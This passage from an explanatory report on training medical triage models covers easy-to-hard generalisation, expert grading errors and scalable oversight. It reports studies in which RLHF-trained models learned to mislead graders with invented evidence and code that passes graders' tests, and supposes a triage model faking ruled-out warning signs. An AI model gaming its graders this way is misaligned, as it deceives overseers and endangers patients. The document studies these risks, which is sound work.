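How well a model moves from easy problems to hard ones can depend heavily on the training method. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial maths problems that take one to five steps of reasoning, then tested them on problems with up to 18. After reinforcement learning, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 16% to 87% on six-step problems, from 5% to 60% on ten-step problems, and from 3% to 27% on longer ones. On two other sets of artificial problems, fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes made models worse at the harder problems. One possible reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model to copy particular solutions, while reinforcement learning makes it search for its own.

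These harder problems, though, only needed more of the same steps. Some triage cases are similar. For a child with a fever, a rash and a new medicine, the model has to combine three ordinary considerations. But the advice for the child without a spleen depends on a fact that never comes up in ordinary cases.

*MetaLint* (Naik, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic test, since its hard cases require judgement about context. It trained models to check whether computer code follows a written rule of good practice. The training rules were simple enough for an existing program to check, so labels cost almost nothing. The test used rules that such programs can't check. For example, one of Python's random-choice functions is fine in a game but unsafe for generating a password, so the model has to work out what the code is for.

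Fine-tuning on the easy rules lowered the model's F1 score for detecting violations of the hard ones from 25.9% to 13.8%. Naik and colleagues then trained it to prefer its more accurate answers over its less accurate ones, still using only easy rules, and the score rose to 70.4%. But the model was much worse at finding the exact lines at fault, with a score of 25.0%. It also reported violations in 24.5% of the files that had none, which would be far too many false alarms for triage.

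The model also needed to be given the relevant rule. Naik and colleagues trained another version on the same code with only a general instruction to find problems, and it scored 0% on the hard rules. This suggests that the version given the rules had learned how to apply a written rule, and could then apply a harder one. Developers of a triage model might get a similar benefit by including the doctors' written guidance on missing spleens in the prompt, during both training and use. The model could then practise following guidance on ordinary cases. Somebody would still have to write the guidance for each rare condition.

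### How many of the cases should be hard

Translators often have to follow a glossary of required terms. Spanish programmers, for instance, expect "pull request" to stay in English. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, trained versions of a translation model to follow glossaries. Each version saw the same number of glossary examples, and only the share of hard ones varied. An example counted as hard if the model had missed a required term when translating it without the glossary.

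The model used the right term 78.7% of the time with no hard examples and 89.9% of the time with only hard ones. A mixture with 25% hard examples reached about 86.7%, which is 71% of the full improvement. Raising the share of hard examples from 25% to 50% produced no measurable further improvement.

A random sample did almost as well as the all-hard set, at about 88.6%, because around half of the source material was already hard for the model. If only 5% of triage conversations are hard for the model, a random sample will be much closer to the set with no hard examples.

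The experiment is unusually favourable to hard examples. An easy example, where the model would have chosen the right term anyway, gives it no practice in following the glossary, because it can ignore the glossary and still be correct. Triage has similar cases. Suppose the model's usual advice for a fever is to rest and drink fluids. A thousand ordinary fevers won't teach it to check the child's age, because the usual advice is right whether it checks or not. It has to learn that from cases like a feverish six-week-old, where the usual advice is dangerously wrong. But the glossary supplied a correct answer for every hard example with no extra work, which no hospital could do.

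Difficulty mattered much less in a study of distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained students on three sets of 25,000 maths problems: an easy set that the teacher always solved, a hard set that it never solved, and a random selection. All three sets produced nearly the same final accuracy. Dropping problems that the student could already solve raised accuracy by 0.6 points for one pair of models and 0.4 for another, but gains that small could easily be chance.

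The likely reason is that the teacher gave feedback on every word or piece of a word the student wrote. The student could learn from the teacher's reasoning even on a problem the teacher would get wrong. A pass or fail grade contains far less information, and a pass on a case the model already gets right adds almost none. If doctors write detailed critiques, the choice between easy and hard cases may therefore matter less than Liao and Melero's results suggest, but nobody seems to have tested this with doctors.

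### Whether to start with the easy ones

Many developers train models on simple things first, which is how people usually learn. This is called curriculum learning, and in reinforcement learning there is a mathematical reason for it. As explained earlier, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if all eight of its answers earn the same reward. The chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, where p is the model's success rate. That chance is under 1% when θ − β = 0, 36% at −2, and 86% at −4. Training on a case at −4 therefore mostly wastes computing time until easier cases have raised θ by 2 or more.

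Moving from easy cases to hard ones has had only a small benefit in practice. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a model on grade-school maths problems and repeatedly measured its success rate on each one. Training only on problems of medium difficulty gave 64.5% accuracy. Starting with easy problems and moving up to moderately hard ones gave 65.9%, but moving on to even harder problems brought accuracy down to 64.1%. These are averages of three runs on one set of problems, so the 1.4-point gain is only weak evidence for moving up gradually.

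Their repeated measurement of difficulty is probably more useful than their exact schedule. Individual problems changed difficulty a lot as the model learned, and some became easier and then harder again. An order fixed before the first round will soon be out of date, even if it comes from a good measure of difficulty. How developers measure difficulty may also affect the outcome. *Level Up* (2026) reports better results from curricula based on a series of increasingly strong models than from those based on an older score that ignored each model's strength.

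Mordig and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any order. They tried easy to hard, hard to easy and several mixtures, with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the results were about the same as with random order. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, did find differences when they fine-tuned a small model, but the best order depended on the task:

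| Order of training examples | Sudoku | Maths problems | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 20.5% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| Easy to hard, with half of each stage drawn at random | 19.0% | 39.0% | 58.2% |
| Random | 16.4% | 35.3% | 60.7% |
| Adjusted during training | 23.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% |

To explain this, they measured how much a training step on one level of difficulty helps another:

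relative transfer = (gᵢ · gⱼ) ÷ (gᵢ · gᵢ).

Here gᵢ is the gradient for level i, the direction in which the model's error on that level changes fastest as its parameters change. A value of 1 means training on level j reduces errors on level i as much as training on level i itself. A value of 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it makes the model worse at level i. In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles also helped a lot with the easier ones, so the model could safely finish training on hard puzzles alone. In maths and programming, training on the hardest problems helped much less with easier ones, so the model needed to keep practising those too. The adjusted schedule brought back whichever levels were getting too little help from training on the others.

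A triage team could do a rough version of this without calculating gradients. After each round, it would test the model on ordinary fevers as well as emergencies, and add more ordinary fevers to the next round if accuracy on them had fallen. Mixing easy and hard cases from the start is a sensible default. If the model fails a hard case on every attempt, the developers can repair it as *APTER* does, or set it aside and retry it a round later.

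### Spending 1,000 expert hours

Suppose the developers can pay for 1,000 hours of doctors' time, which costs $105,000 at Mercor's average rate. If a quick case takes 10 minutes and a slow one an hour, they could buy 6,000 quick cases, 1,000 slow ones, or 3,000 quick and 500 slow.

Hase and colleagues tested a similar choice, assuming that each hard example cost twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, easy examples gave better results on hard questions more often than not. Easy examples were also the better choice when 10% of their labels were wrong and 20% of the hard ones were, which is relevant here because doctors are more likely to make mistakes on hard cases. In the triage budget, a hard case costs six times as much as a quick one, which makes quick cases look even better. But Hase and colleagues used a few hundred examples at most, and a model will surely learn less from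 the 6,000th ordinary fever than from the 160th.

Liao and Melero's results suggest counting how many of the purchased cases the model gets wrong. The failure rates in the next table are guesses, as in the earlier example: 70% for slow cases, 4% for quick cases that the developers draw at random, and 20% for quick cases that they pick because two proxy graders disagree on them.

| Purchase | Model wrong, with random quick cases | Model wrong, with selected quick cases |
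|---|---|---|
| 6,000 quick | 240 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 quick and 500 slow | 470 | 950 |
| 1,000 slow | 700 | 700 |

How the developers choose the quick cases matters more than how they divide the money between quick and slow ones. Buying only slow cases gives the most failures to learn from if the quick ones are random, but buying only quick cases gives the most if the developers select them well.

The mixed purchase still seems the best choice. The 1,200 failures in the all-quick purchase would include many cases like the vomiting teenager but very few like the tear in the aorta, and Kordi and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that the model would learn to handle the second kind from the first. Buying only slow cases risks making the model worse at ordinary ones, and leaves it with a sixth as many examples. If the quick cases are selected, the model also gets about 27% of the cases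 in the mixed purchase wrong, close to the 25% that gave Liao and Melero most of their improvement.

This judgement is based on evidence from other kinds of work. Nearly all of these experiments used maths, programming, multiple-choice questions or glossary terms, which have definite right answers. None trained a model on professionals' grades of open-ended advice, where a case can be easy by one criterion and hard by another. The 25% figure comes from a single translation model and could be quite wrong for medicine.

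The developers can check some of this before they spend the whole budget. They could use the first 100 hours to collect 300 quick cases and 50 slow ones, train the model only on the quick cases, and test it on the slow ones before and after. If it goes from 15 right answers to 30, training on quick cases is carrying over to slow ones, and most of the remaining budget can go on quick cases. If it goes from 15 to 17, which could be chance, they should collect more slow cases for training and keep the original 50 for testing.

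## When cases become too hard for the experts to judge reliably

Testing a model on 50 slow cases only works if the doctors grade those cases correctly. So far the main limit has been time, since the doctors could judge most replies well but couldn't read enough of them. But a doctor can also get a case wrong with all the time she wants. Suppose a man with a tear in his aorta writes that he felt a sudden pain in his back while lifting a box, and the model tells him to rest and take a painkiller. If most doctors also think he pulled a muscle, they will give the dangerous reply full marks, and paying for more of their time won't help.

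### What wrong grades teach

Random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose doctors approve right replies 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, and a reply gets a reward of 1 if approved and 0 if not. Right replies then average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so training still favours right replies, but more slowly than if the doctors made no mistakes.

Each doctor has only a 30% chance of spotting the tear in the aorta. Those who spot it approve "go to hospital now" and reject "rest", and the others do the opposite. The right reply scores 0.3 on average and the dangerous one 0.7, so training makes the dangerous reply more likely. A majority vote would widen the gap.

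Wrong example answers also teach errors. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) fine-tuned larger language models on flawed answers that small ones had written to maths, database and general questions. The larger models did better than the small ones, so they hadn't copied every mistake, but they did much worse than the same models trained on correct answers.

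### Answers that persuade the graders

A model trained on people's approval could also learn to make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two small models that are now very old. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Both tasks had correct answers, but the models were trained on stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, these were reward models trained on people's judgements. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people checking code had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

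Wen and colleagues then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten.

| | Reading, reward from judgements of this task | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
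| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the share of the models' answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely rose. In the first column, the readers did worse than chance.

The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the students' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the student's first test. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

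The short time limits make it unclear how much of this applies to doctors, since the readers might have caught most of the errors with an hour per answer. But the models had learned to exploit whatever checks people actually used, and doctors use shortcuts too. A triage model could learn that doctors trust replies that list warning signs as "ruled out", and write such a list without having asked about any of them.

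### Problems that training hides

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, makes a more general objection to feedback loops in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on her dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same problems as before. Wentworth argues that RLHF similarly removes the faults people notice and leaves the ones they overlook. If a team repeats the training until it sees no more problems, those that remain will be the ones people are worst at seeing. This can happen even if the model isn't very capable and doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

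Suppose the first triage model gives 100 dangerous replies in a test and the doctors recognise 90 of them. Retraining fixes 70 of the 90 and makes the other 20 sound right without making them safe. The doctors now find nothing wrong, but they miss 30 dangerous replies, up from 10 before retraining.

These numbers also suggest the best response to Wentworth, which is that patients are better off with 30 dangerous replies than with 100, whether or not the doctors can see them. Feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and the balance depends on how well people judge. Wen and colleagues found that when they trained on the correct answers instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. So better judging should shift the balance towards fixing problems.

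The disagreement is partly about the stakes. Wentworth is mainly worried about AI systems so powerful that a single hidden failure could kill everyone. For triage, fewer failures is real progress, but the fact that doctors found none would be a very bad reason to release the model more widely.

### Why AI researchers would be hard to supervise

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a related argument about a plan to have AI systems do the research on making later AI systems safe. They think the plan could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research aren't deliberately sabotaging it.

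Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in a consistent direction. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus also has no clear criteria, but people do it well. One example of a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task is deciding what an experiment on a small, harmless model implies about a much more capable one. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten depend on one shared assumption and in effect repeat a single finding, the odds only double.

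Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI systems to be harder to find. Training on human approval would leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them, or use arguments that nobody can follow. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, and they could produce far more papers than people have time to check.

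Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Here, the first clear sign of a mistake might come after a dangerous system has been released. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that the AI systems doing the research have to do these tasks well from the start, and that direct human feedback can't teach them to.

This is an argument rather than an experiment. People caught the errors it cites from current models, such as false claims to have finished a programming task, so those errors are weak evidence about errors that nobody catches. Triage judgements are also easier to check than safety research, because the man with back pain may have a scan the next day that shows what was wrong. That result is then in a hospital record, even if the developers seldom see it.

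Bowkis and colleagues name two main remedies, but both have gaps. Developers can train a model on similar tasks that people judge well and hope the skill carries over, but they can't check whether it has without judging the hard task. Or they can use scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Choosing better judges or organising their discussions more carefully might help a little, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt it would be enough.

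### Breaking a judgement into parts

One of the oldest proposals for scalable oversight is to split a hard judgement into easier ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes a way to train a model like this:

1. People demonstrate very small tasks, and the model learns to do them.
2. People take slightly larger tasks and split them into small ones, which the model solves.
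3. The combined solutions become training examples, so the model learns to do the larger tasks directly.
4. People split still larger tasks into pieces of the size the model has just learned, and the process repeats.

The method assumes that people can split a larger task and do the smallest pieces, even if they couldn't judge the whole. For the man with back pain, a doctor might answer separate questions about which conditions cause sudden pain, which of these could kill him within a day, and what to ask him to rule them out. A doctor who would have approved "rest" could easily think of the aorta while answering the second question.

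OpenAI tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The method did about as well as training on the correct answers, without using them. But a program split up the problems and no person took part, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split up a real judgement.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the pieces will still need difficult judgement, and that the answers can be hard to combine. Suppose a baby is a little sleepy, breathing slightly fast and feeding slightly less than usual. A doctor who saw each sign separately might call all three mild, while a doctor who saw them together would send the baby to hospital. Splitting the case could therefore do harm here, although it would help in the aorta case.

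### Critiques and debate

Another model can write a critique of an answer for the expert to check, since it is often easier to confirm a fault than to notice it. For example, a doctor may not notice that a reply never asked whether the back pain began suddenly, but can confirm it immediately once a critique points it out. According to Ye and colleagues, McAleese and colleagues found flaws in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, so there are probably errors for critiques to find.

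In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and questions on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. In their main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants had started with a false belief about the subject.

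Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, each person questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. An ordinary chatbot's reply is more like the single model's argument, since it comes without an opposing argument.

The gain from debate is encouraging, but people still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the difference between the two final scores could easily be chance. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues took votes within small groups and gave confident people more weight. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

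AI judges did not reliably benefit. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. A debate format that helps doctors may therefore not help a proxy grader.

Earlier results with people are mixed too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 better than a single adviser did. But the largest improvement, 15.2%, was among people who already held mainstream beliefs, even though sceptics had more to correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tried asking people to consider an AI system's arguments for both answers, and giving them guidance on researching its claims. It concluded that useful help is difficult to provide when a system is usually, but not always, right, as a triage model is.

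None of these experiments trained a model on the judges' decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did. One model solved a problem, another criticised the solution, and the first replied before an AI judge decided. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that debate training makes models exploit their grader less than ordinary training on AI feedback does. The result is promising, but doctors might have different weaknesses from an AI judge.

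### Repairing the examples instead of rewarding the model

Ye and colleagues suggest a different use for unreliable judgements. In iterative label refinement, people still compare two answers, but their choices decide which training examples to replace:

1. The developers split the example answers into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Each model writes new answers to the questions in the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat the old ones.
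3. People compare each old answer with the new one.
4. New answers that people prefer replace the old ones, up to a limit of 15% of the examples in each round for most of the experiments.
5. The developers train a fresh model on the repaired examples and repeat the process.

Ye and colleagues compared repairing the examples with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. They first used small language models in place of unreliable people. In this setting, DPO helped little or not at all and sometimes made the model worse, while repairing the examples helped in all four experiments, though by less than 10 percentage points. DPO needed a strong penalty on changing the model to prevent over-optimisation, but that penalty also kept the model from unlearning the mistakes in the original examples. Starting again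 with a fresh model avoids this conflict.

They also tried it with real people, who wrote 1,000 answers in a minute or two each and then made 1,000 comparisons per round for each method. One person explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest that nobody has mapped, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. The repair method again did better than DPO after two rounds, according to an AI grader.

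These people wrote poor answers in a hurry but seem to have compared answers fairly well, so their situation is much easier than the aorta case. Suppose the old example is wrong and the new one right in 100 pairs, and the reverse in another 100. Doctors who pick the right answer 70% of the time will repair 70 examples and spoil 30, but if they pick it only 30% of the time, they will repair 30 and spoil 70. The method can correct doctors' careless writing, but it would make the training examples worse on cases that most of them misjudge.

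### Relying on easier cases

Developers could leave out the cases that doctors misjudge and train only on those they judge well. The experiments on difficulty in the previous section gave mixed results about how far such training carries over to harder cases, and they mostly used ordinary test sets. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces data sets with problems that developers are likely to face when nobody can label the data reliably.

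Canavan and colleagues tested ways to draw out a model's own knowledge. Some methods put examples in the prompt that the model had labelled itself. Others used a probe, a simple formula that estimates whether a statement is true from the numbers inside the model as it processes the statement. They trained one probe on very easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They trained others without labels, to find a pattern that separated each statement from its opposite. They also hoped to get better results by combining many probes, or by mixing labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones.

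| Difficulty | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something stands out more than the truth | Pairs of right and wrong maths solutions, with a character in the prompt agreeing with one chosen at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| Nearly all the training examples are of one kind | Sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of them harmless | Only the probe trained on easy statements scored above 0.75, and only with the larger of two models |
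| Some questions have no right answer | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Every method was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths |

(The scores in the second row give the chance of ranking a harmless sequence above a malicious one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

A triage model would face all of these problems. If a patient writes that his sister, a nurse, thinks he has pulled a muscle, a method that detects agreement instead of truth would favour "rest". Few of the replies in the pool will be dangerous. A method that assigns high confidence to political opinions would probably assign just as much to the claim that the child with the Friday-evening fever must be seen that night.

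The probe trained on easy statements did best with rare malicious commands, scoring 0.87 with the larger model and 0.67 with the smaller one. This somewhat supports relying on easy cases, but the result depended heavily on the model. Combining methods helped in some cases but did not reliably solve any of the difficulties.

Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, which is how most developers would use easy cases. Ordinary back pain is also much closer to a torn aorta than comparing numbers is to detecting malicious commands. Easy triage cases might therefore work better, but if they failed, no one could tell from the doctors' grades.

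### Testing a method by sandwiching

To test these methods, developers need cases where the supervisors are unreliable but someone else knows the answer. Sandwiching sets up such cases deliberately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) credits the idea to Ajeya Cotra, who proposed it in 2021. The model is "sandwiched" between two groups of people, one less expert at the task than the model and one more expert. The less expert group supervises the model using the method under test, and the experts grade the result. Developers must keep the experts and any data they have labelled out of the training entirely, because otherwise the test would partly measure the experts' help.

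For triage, first-year medical students could supervise one model unaided and another with the help of debates. Emergency physicians would then grade both models' replies without knowing which model wrote each one. Suppose 60% of replies are acceptable from the first model, 75% from the second, and 85% from a third that the physicians trained themselves. Debate would have closed (75 − 60) ÷ (85 − 60), or 60%, of the gap between the students' unaided supervision and the physicians' supervision.

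A good result wouldn't prove that debate helps the physicians with their own hardest cases, because a textbook can correct students' mistakes, but a physician who misses the aorta may be following the textbook. The developers would also need to repeat the test with newer models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes an earlier study in which four kinds of oversight, including debate, all succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

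Bowkis and colleagues suggest another source of answers: finished research whose results the model hasn't seen. The medical equivalent would be old cases that a scan or an operation later settled. The developers could remove the final diagnosis, have physicians supervise the model using only what the patient said at the start, and then check both the physicians and the model against the scan or operation. This would leave out patients whom nobody thought to scan. If the physicians approve more of the model's replies after every round but the replies fit the scans no better, the model is learning to convince the physicians.

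## Measuring whether rare and ambiguous cases are covered

Scans and operations can supply reliable answers, but only for the cases that the developers collect. A test of 500 such cases could easily contain no babies with a fever, and the developers couldn't tell from the model's score. They therefore need to measure coverage, which is the share of real-world input types that appear in their training or test cases. If they can list the types, they can count how many appear. They have to estimate the coverage of unlisted types from the cases they have seen.

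### Filling in a grid

Suppose the doctors describe every triage case by five features: age (five bands), main symptom (ten), medical history (six types), length of illness (four bands) and who is writing (three types). That makes 3,600 combinations. Grading one case of each would take the doctors 300 hours at five minutes per case. Adding three more features with four values each would raise this to 19,200 hours.

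Combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, makes the job smaller by counting combinations of only a few features at a time. For pairs,

pair coverage = pairs of values that appear in at least one case ÷ pairs that could occur.

The triage grid has 299 pairs, such as "under three months" with "fever". A few don't count because they can't occur, such as a six-week-old writing to a chatbot. Each case has five features, which form ten pairs. Covering all the pairs takes at least 60 cases, because each of the ten symptoms has to appear with each of the six types of history. A well-chosen set wouldn't need many more.

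*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures in ordinary software. This is the argument for counting only pairs or triples, but it is much less clear that the same is true of language models. Triage certainly has cases in which no pair of symptoms is alarming, such as a baby who is a little sleepy, breathing slightly fast and feeding slightly less, and a grid with one "main symptom" per case can't describe her condition.

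Developers can use the same counts to compare two sets of data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a way to measure what share of the combinations in one set are missing from another. If the conversation logs contain 240 pairs and the test contains 210 of them, the test lacks 12.5% of the pairs that users have already asked about, and the developers know which 30 to collect.

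All these figures depend on how the doctors draw the grid. They have to divide numerical features such as age into bands, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) points out. If the youngest band is "under one year", a ten-month-old with a fever falls in the same cell as a six-week-old with a fever, who is in far more danger.

Coverage can be measured by sorting cases into the cells of a grid, but a fine grid soon has too few examples in each cell. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) counts a cell as covered only if it holds a minimum number of examples, and estimates what share of use falls in the other cells. The paper sorts 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code, and about 95% fall in cells with fewer than five examples. It also sorts 1,533 recordings from wearable sensors into 14 activities, then divides the same recordings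 into 78 cells by adding the sensor's angle and the intensity of movement. The finer division raises the share of recordings in poorly covered cells. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the grid, since a team could raise the figure just by merging cells.

Filling the whole grid doesn't show that the test covers features nobody listed. Suppose the six types of medical history include asthma and diabetes but not a missing spleen. The test could then cover all 3,600 combinations without including a child who has no spleen. Adding the feature would fix this, but somebody has to think of it first.

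### Estimating how much is still unseen

A random sample of real conversations contains some evidence about the kinds it missed. Suppose the doctors draw 2,000 conversations at random, sort them into kinds without using a fixed list, and find that 60 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ cases = 60 ÷ 2,000 = 3%.

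I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and largely credited the idea to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. One way to see why it works is to pick any of the 2,000 conversations and imagine it arrived last. It would have been of a new kind only if no other conversation in the sample was of the same kind, which is true of 60 of the 2,000.

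If 3% of conversations belong to kinds the doctors have never seen, that is 30,000 in a million. The estimate doesn't show how many kinds there are. There might be 30 that each make up one conversation in 1,000, or 3,000 that each make up one in 100,000. It also doesn't show whether they are hard, since a new kind could be as simple as the swallowed button battery.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error in this kind of estimate that holds whatever mixture of kinds occurs in use. For 2,000 cases and 95% confidence, the bound is about 11 percentage points, so an estimate of 3% means the true figure is between 0% and 14%. The error is usually much smaller. If another 30 kinds appeared exactly twice, the standard approximation gives a margin of about one percentage point.

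The method assumes that the conversations are independent random draws from the use the developers care about. Adding cases from adversarial writing or keyword searches would break this assumption, because those cases wouldn't appear in the sample at their natural rate. Developers would also learn little about heatstroke from a sample taken in January. Repeat users cause a less obvious problem. If one worried father writes three times about his son's rare blood disorder, that kind of case appears three times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low.

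The doctors also have to decide when two cases are of the same kind. If one doctor writes "no spleen, fever" and another writes "asplenic child with a temperature", a program that matches text will count them as two kinds seen once each instead of one kind seen twice. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats its own Good–Turing estimates as upper bounds because of this effect.

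A label that is too broad has the opposite effect and is more dangerous. If the parent never mentions the missing spleen, the doctors will label the conversation as ordinary fever, which they have seen hundreds of times. The Good–Turing estimate only reflects differences that somebody recorded, so this child doesn't add to the 3%.

### Failures that two teams missed

Capture–recapture estimates how many failure types remain undiscovered. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For triage, two teams could search for the model's failures separately and compare lists. Suppose team A finds 30 types of failure, such as recommending aspirin for a child, team B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The method would estimate 40 types in total (30 × 24 ÷ 18). The teams have found 36 different types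 between them, so about four would remain undiscovered.

Team B found 18 of team A's 30, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the failure types, its 24 are 60% of the total, so

total ≈ (30 × 24) ÷ 18 = 40.

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different types, which leaves about 4 unfound.

An estimate this small is very uncertain. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derived a more careful formula:

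average number missed = (A's finds − shared + 1) × (B's finds − shared + 1) ÷ (shared − 2).

This gives an estimate of (13 × 7) ÷ 16, or about 5.7, missed types, with a standard deviation of about 4.0 by their formula. So the teams may have missed anywhere from one type to a dozen. Both formulas are exact when each team stops after a set number of finds, and approximate when the teams look for everything.

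The calculation also relies on the teams working independently and every type being equally easy to find. Suppose the model really has 60 types of failure, and 20 of them involve conditions that neither team has ever treated. One team could still find 30 of the remaining 40 types and the other 24, with 18 in common. The estimate would again be 4 unfound types, but the true number would be 24. The error wouldn't show in the three counts, because types that neither team can find don't affect them.

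If the teams divide the work, the estimate will be too high. For example, if one team attacks advice about children and the other attacks advice about adults, the overlap might fall to 6, which would raise the estimated total to 120.

In practice the estimates are more often too low. Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults a code review missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested the method on data from real inspections and concluded that with fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. Two emergency physicians from the same hospital are therefore a poor choice of searchers, and two copies of one language model are probably worse. At least four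 searchers with different training would be better. Even then, a search that finds no risks doesn't show that the risks are low, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

### What a clean test proves

A list of 36 failure types doesn't show how often any of them happens. For that, the doctors need random cases again. Suppose they grade 300 random replies and find no failures at all. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% the chance is about 5%, and at higher rates it is lower still. The doctors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. This is called the rule of three, because for n cases without a failure

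upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If one of the 300 replies fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If the developers then retrain the model on that case, they need to test it on 300 new cases to get back to 1%, because the original 300 are no longer a fair sample of the cases the retrained model will be given.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this kind of calculation to argue that safety tests are good evidence about common failures and almost none about very rare ones. AdvBench, a public safety test, has 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output one time in 1,000 would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and a model with half that failure rate would do so 77% of the time. Passing every prompt is therefore weak evidence about which of the two models was tested. To halve the odds that the failure rate is one in 100,000 rather than one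 in 200,000, a developer would need the model to pass nearly 140,000 prompts without a failure.

The rule limits only the average failure rate. A model could misjudge every feverish child without a spleen and still be well within the 1% limit, because such children are rare. The doctors would need about 300 of these cases to show that the model fails on no more than 1% of them.

Reviewers must also recognise failures. If they notice only 30% of the bad replies, as with the tear in the aorta, finding no failures in 300 cases puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3.3% instead of 1%. The cases must also be independent. If the 300 are ten near-identical variants of each of 30 cases, the sample could be little more informative than 30 independent cases, which would give a limit of about 10%.

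Finally, the model may give a different answer each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a small Llama model answered each of a set of risky prompts 20 times. A single answer agreed with the majority of the 20 only 92.5% of the time. The rule of three still holds, since a parent also gets one answer. But this variation is a good reason not to mark a rare case as safe just because the model handled it once.

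### Correcting a test that has too many hard cases

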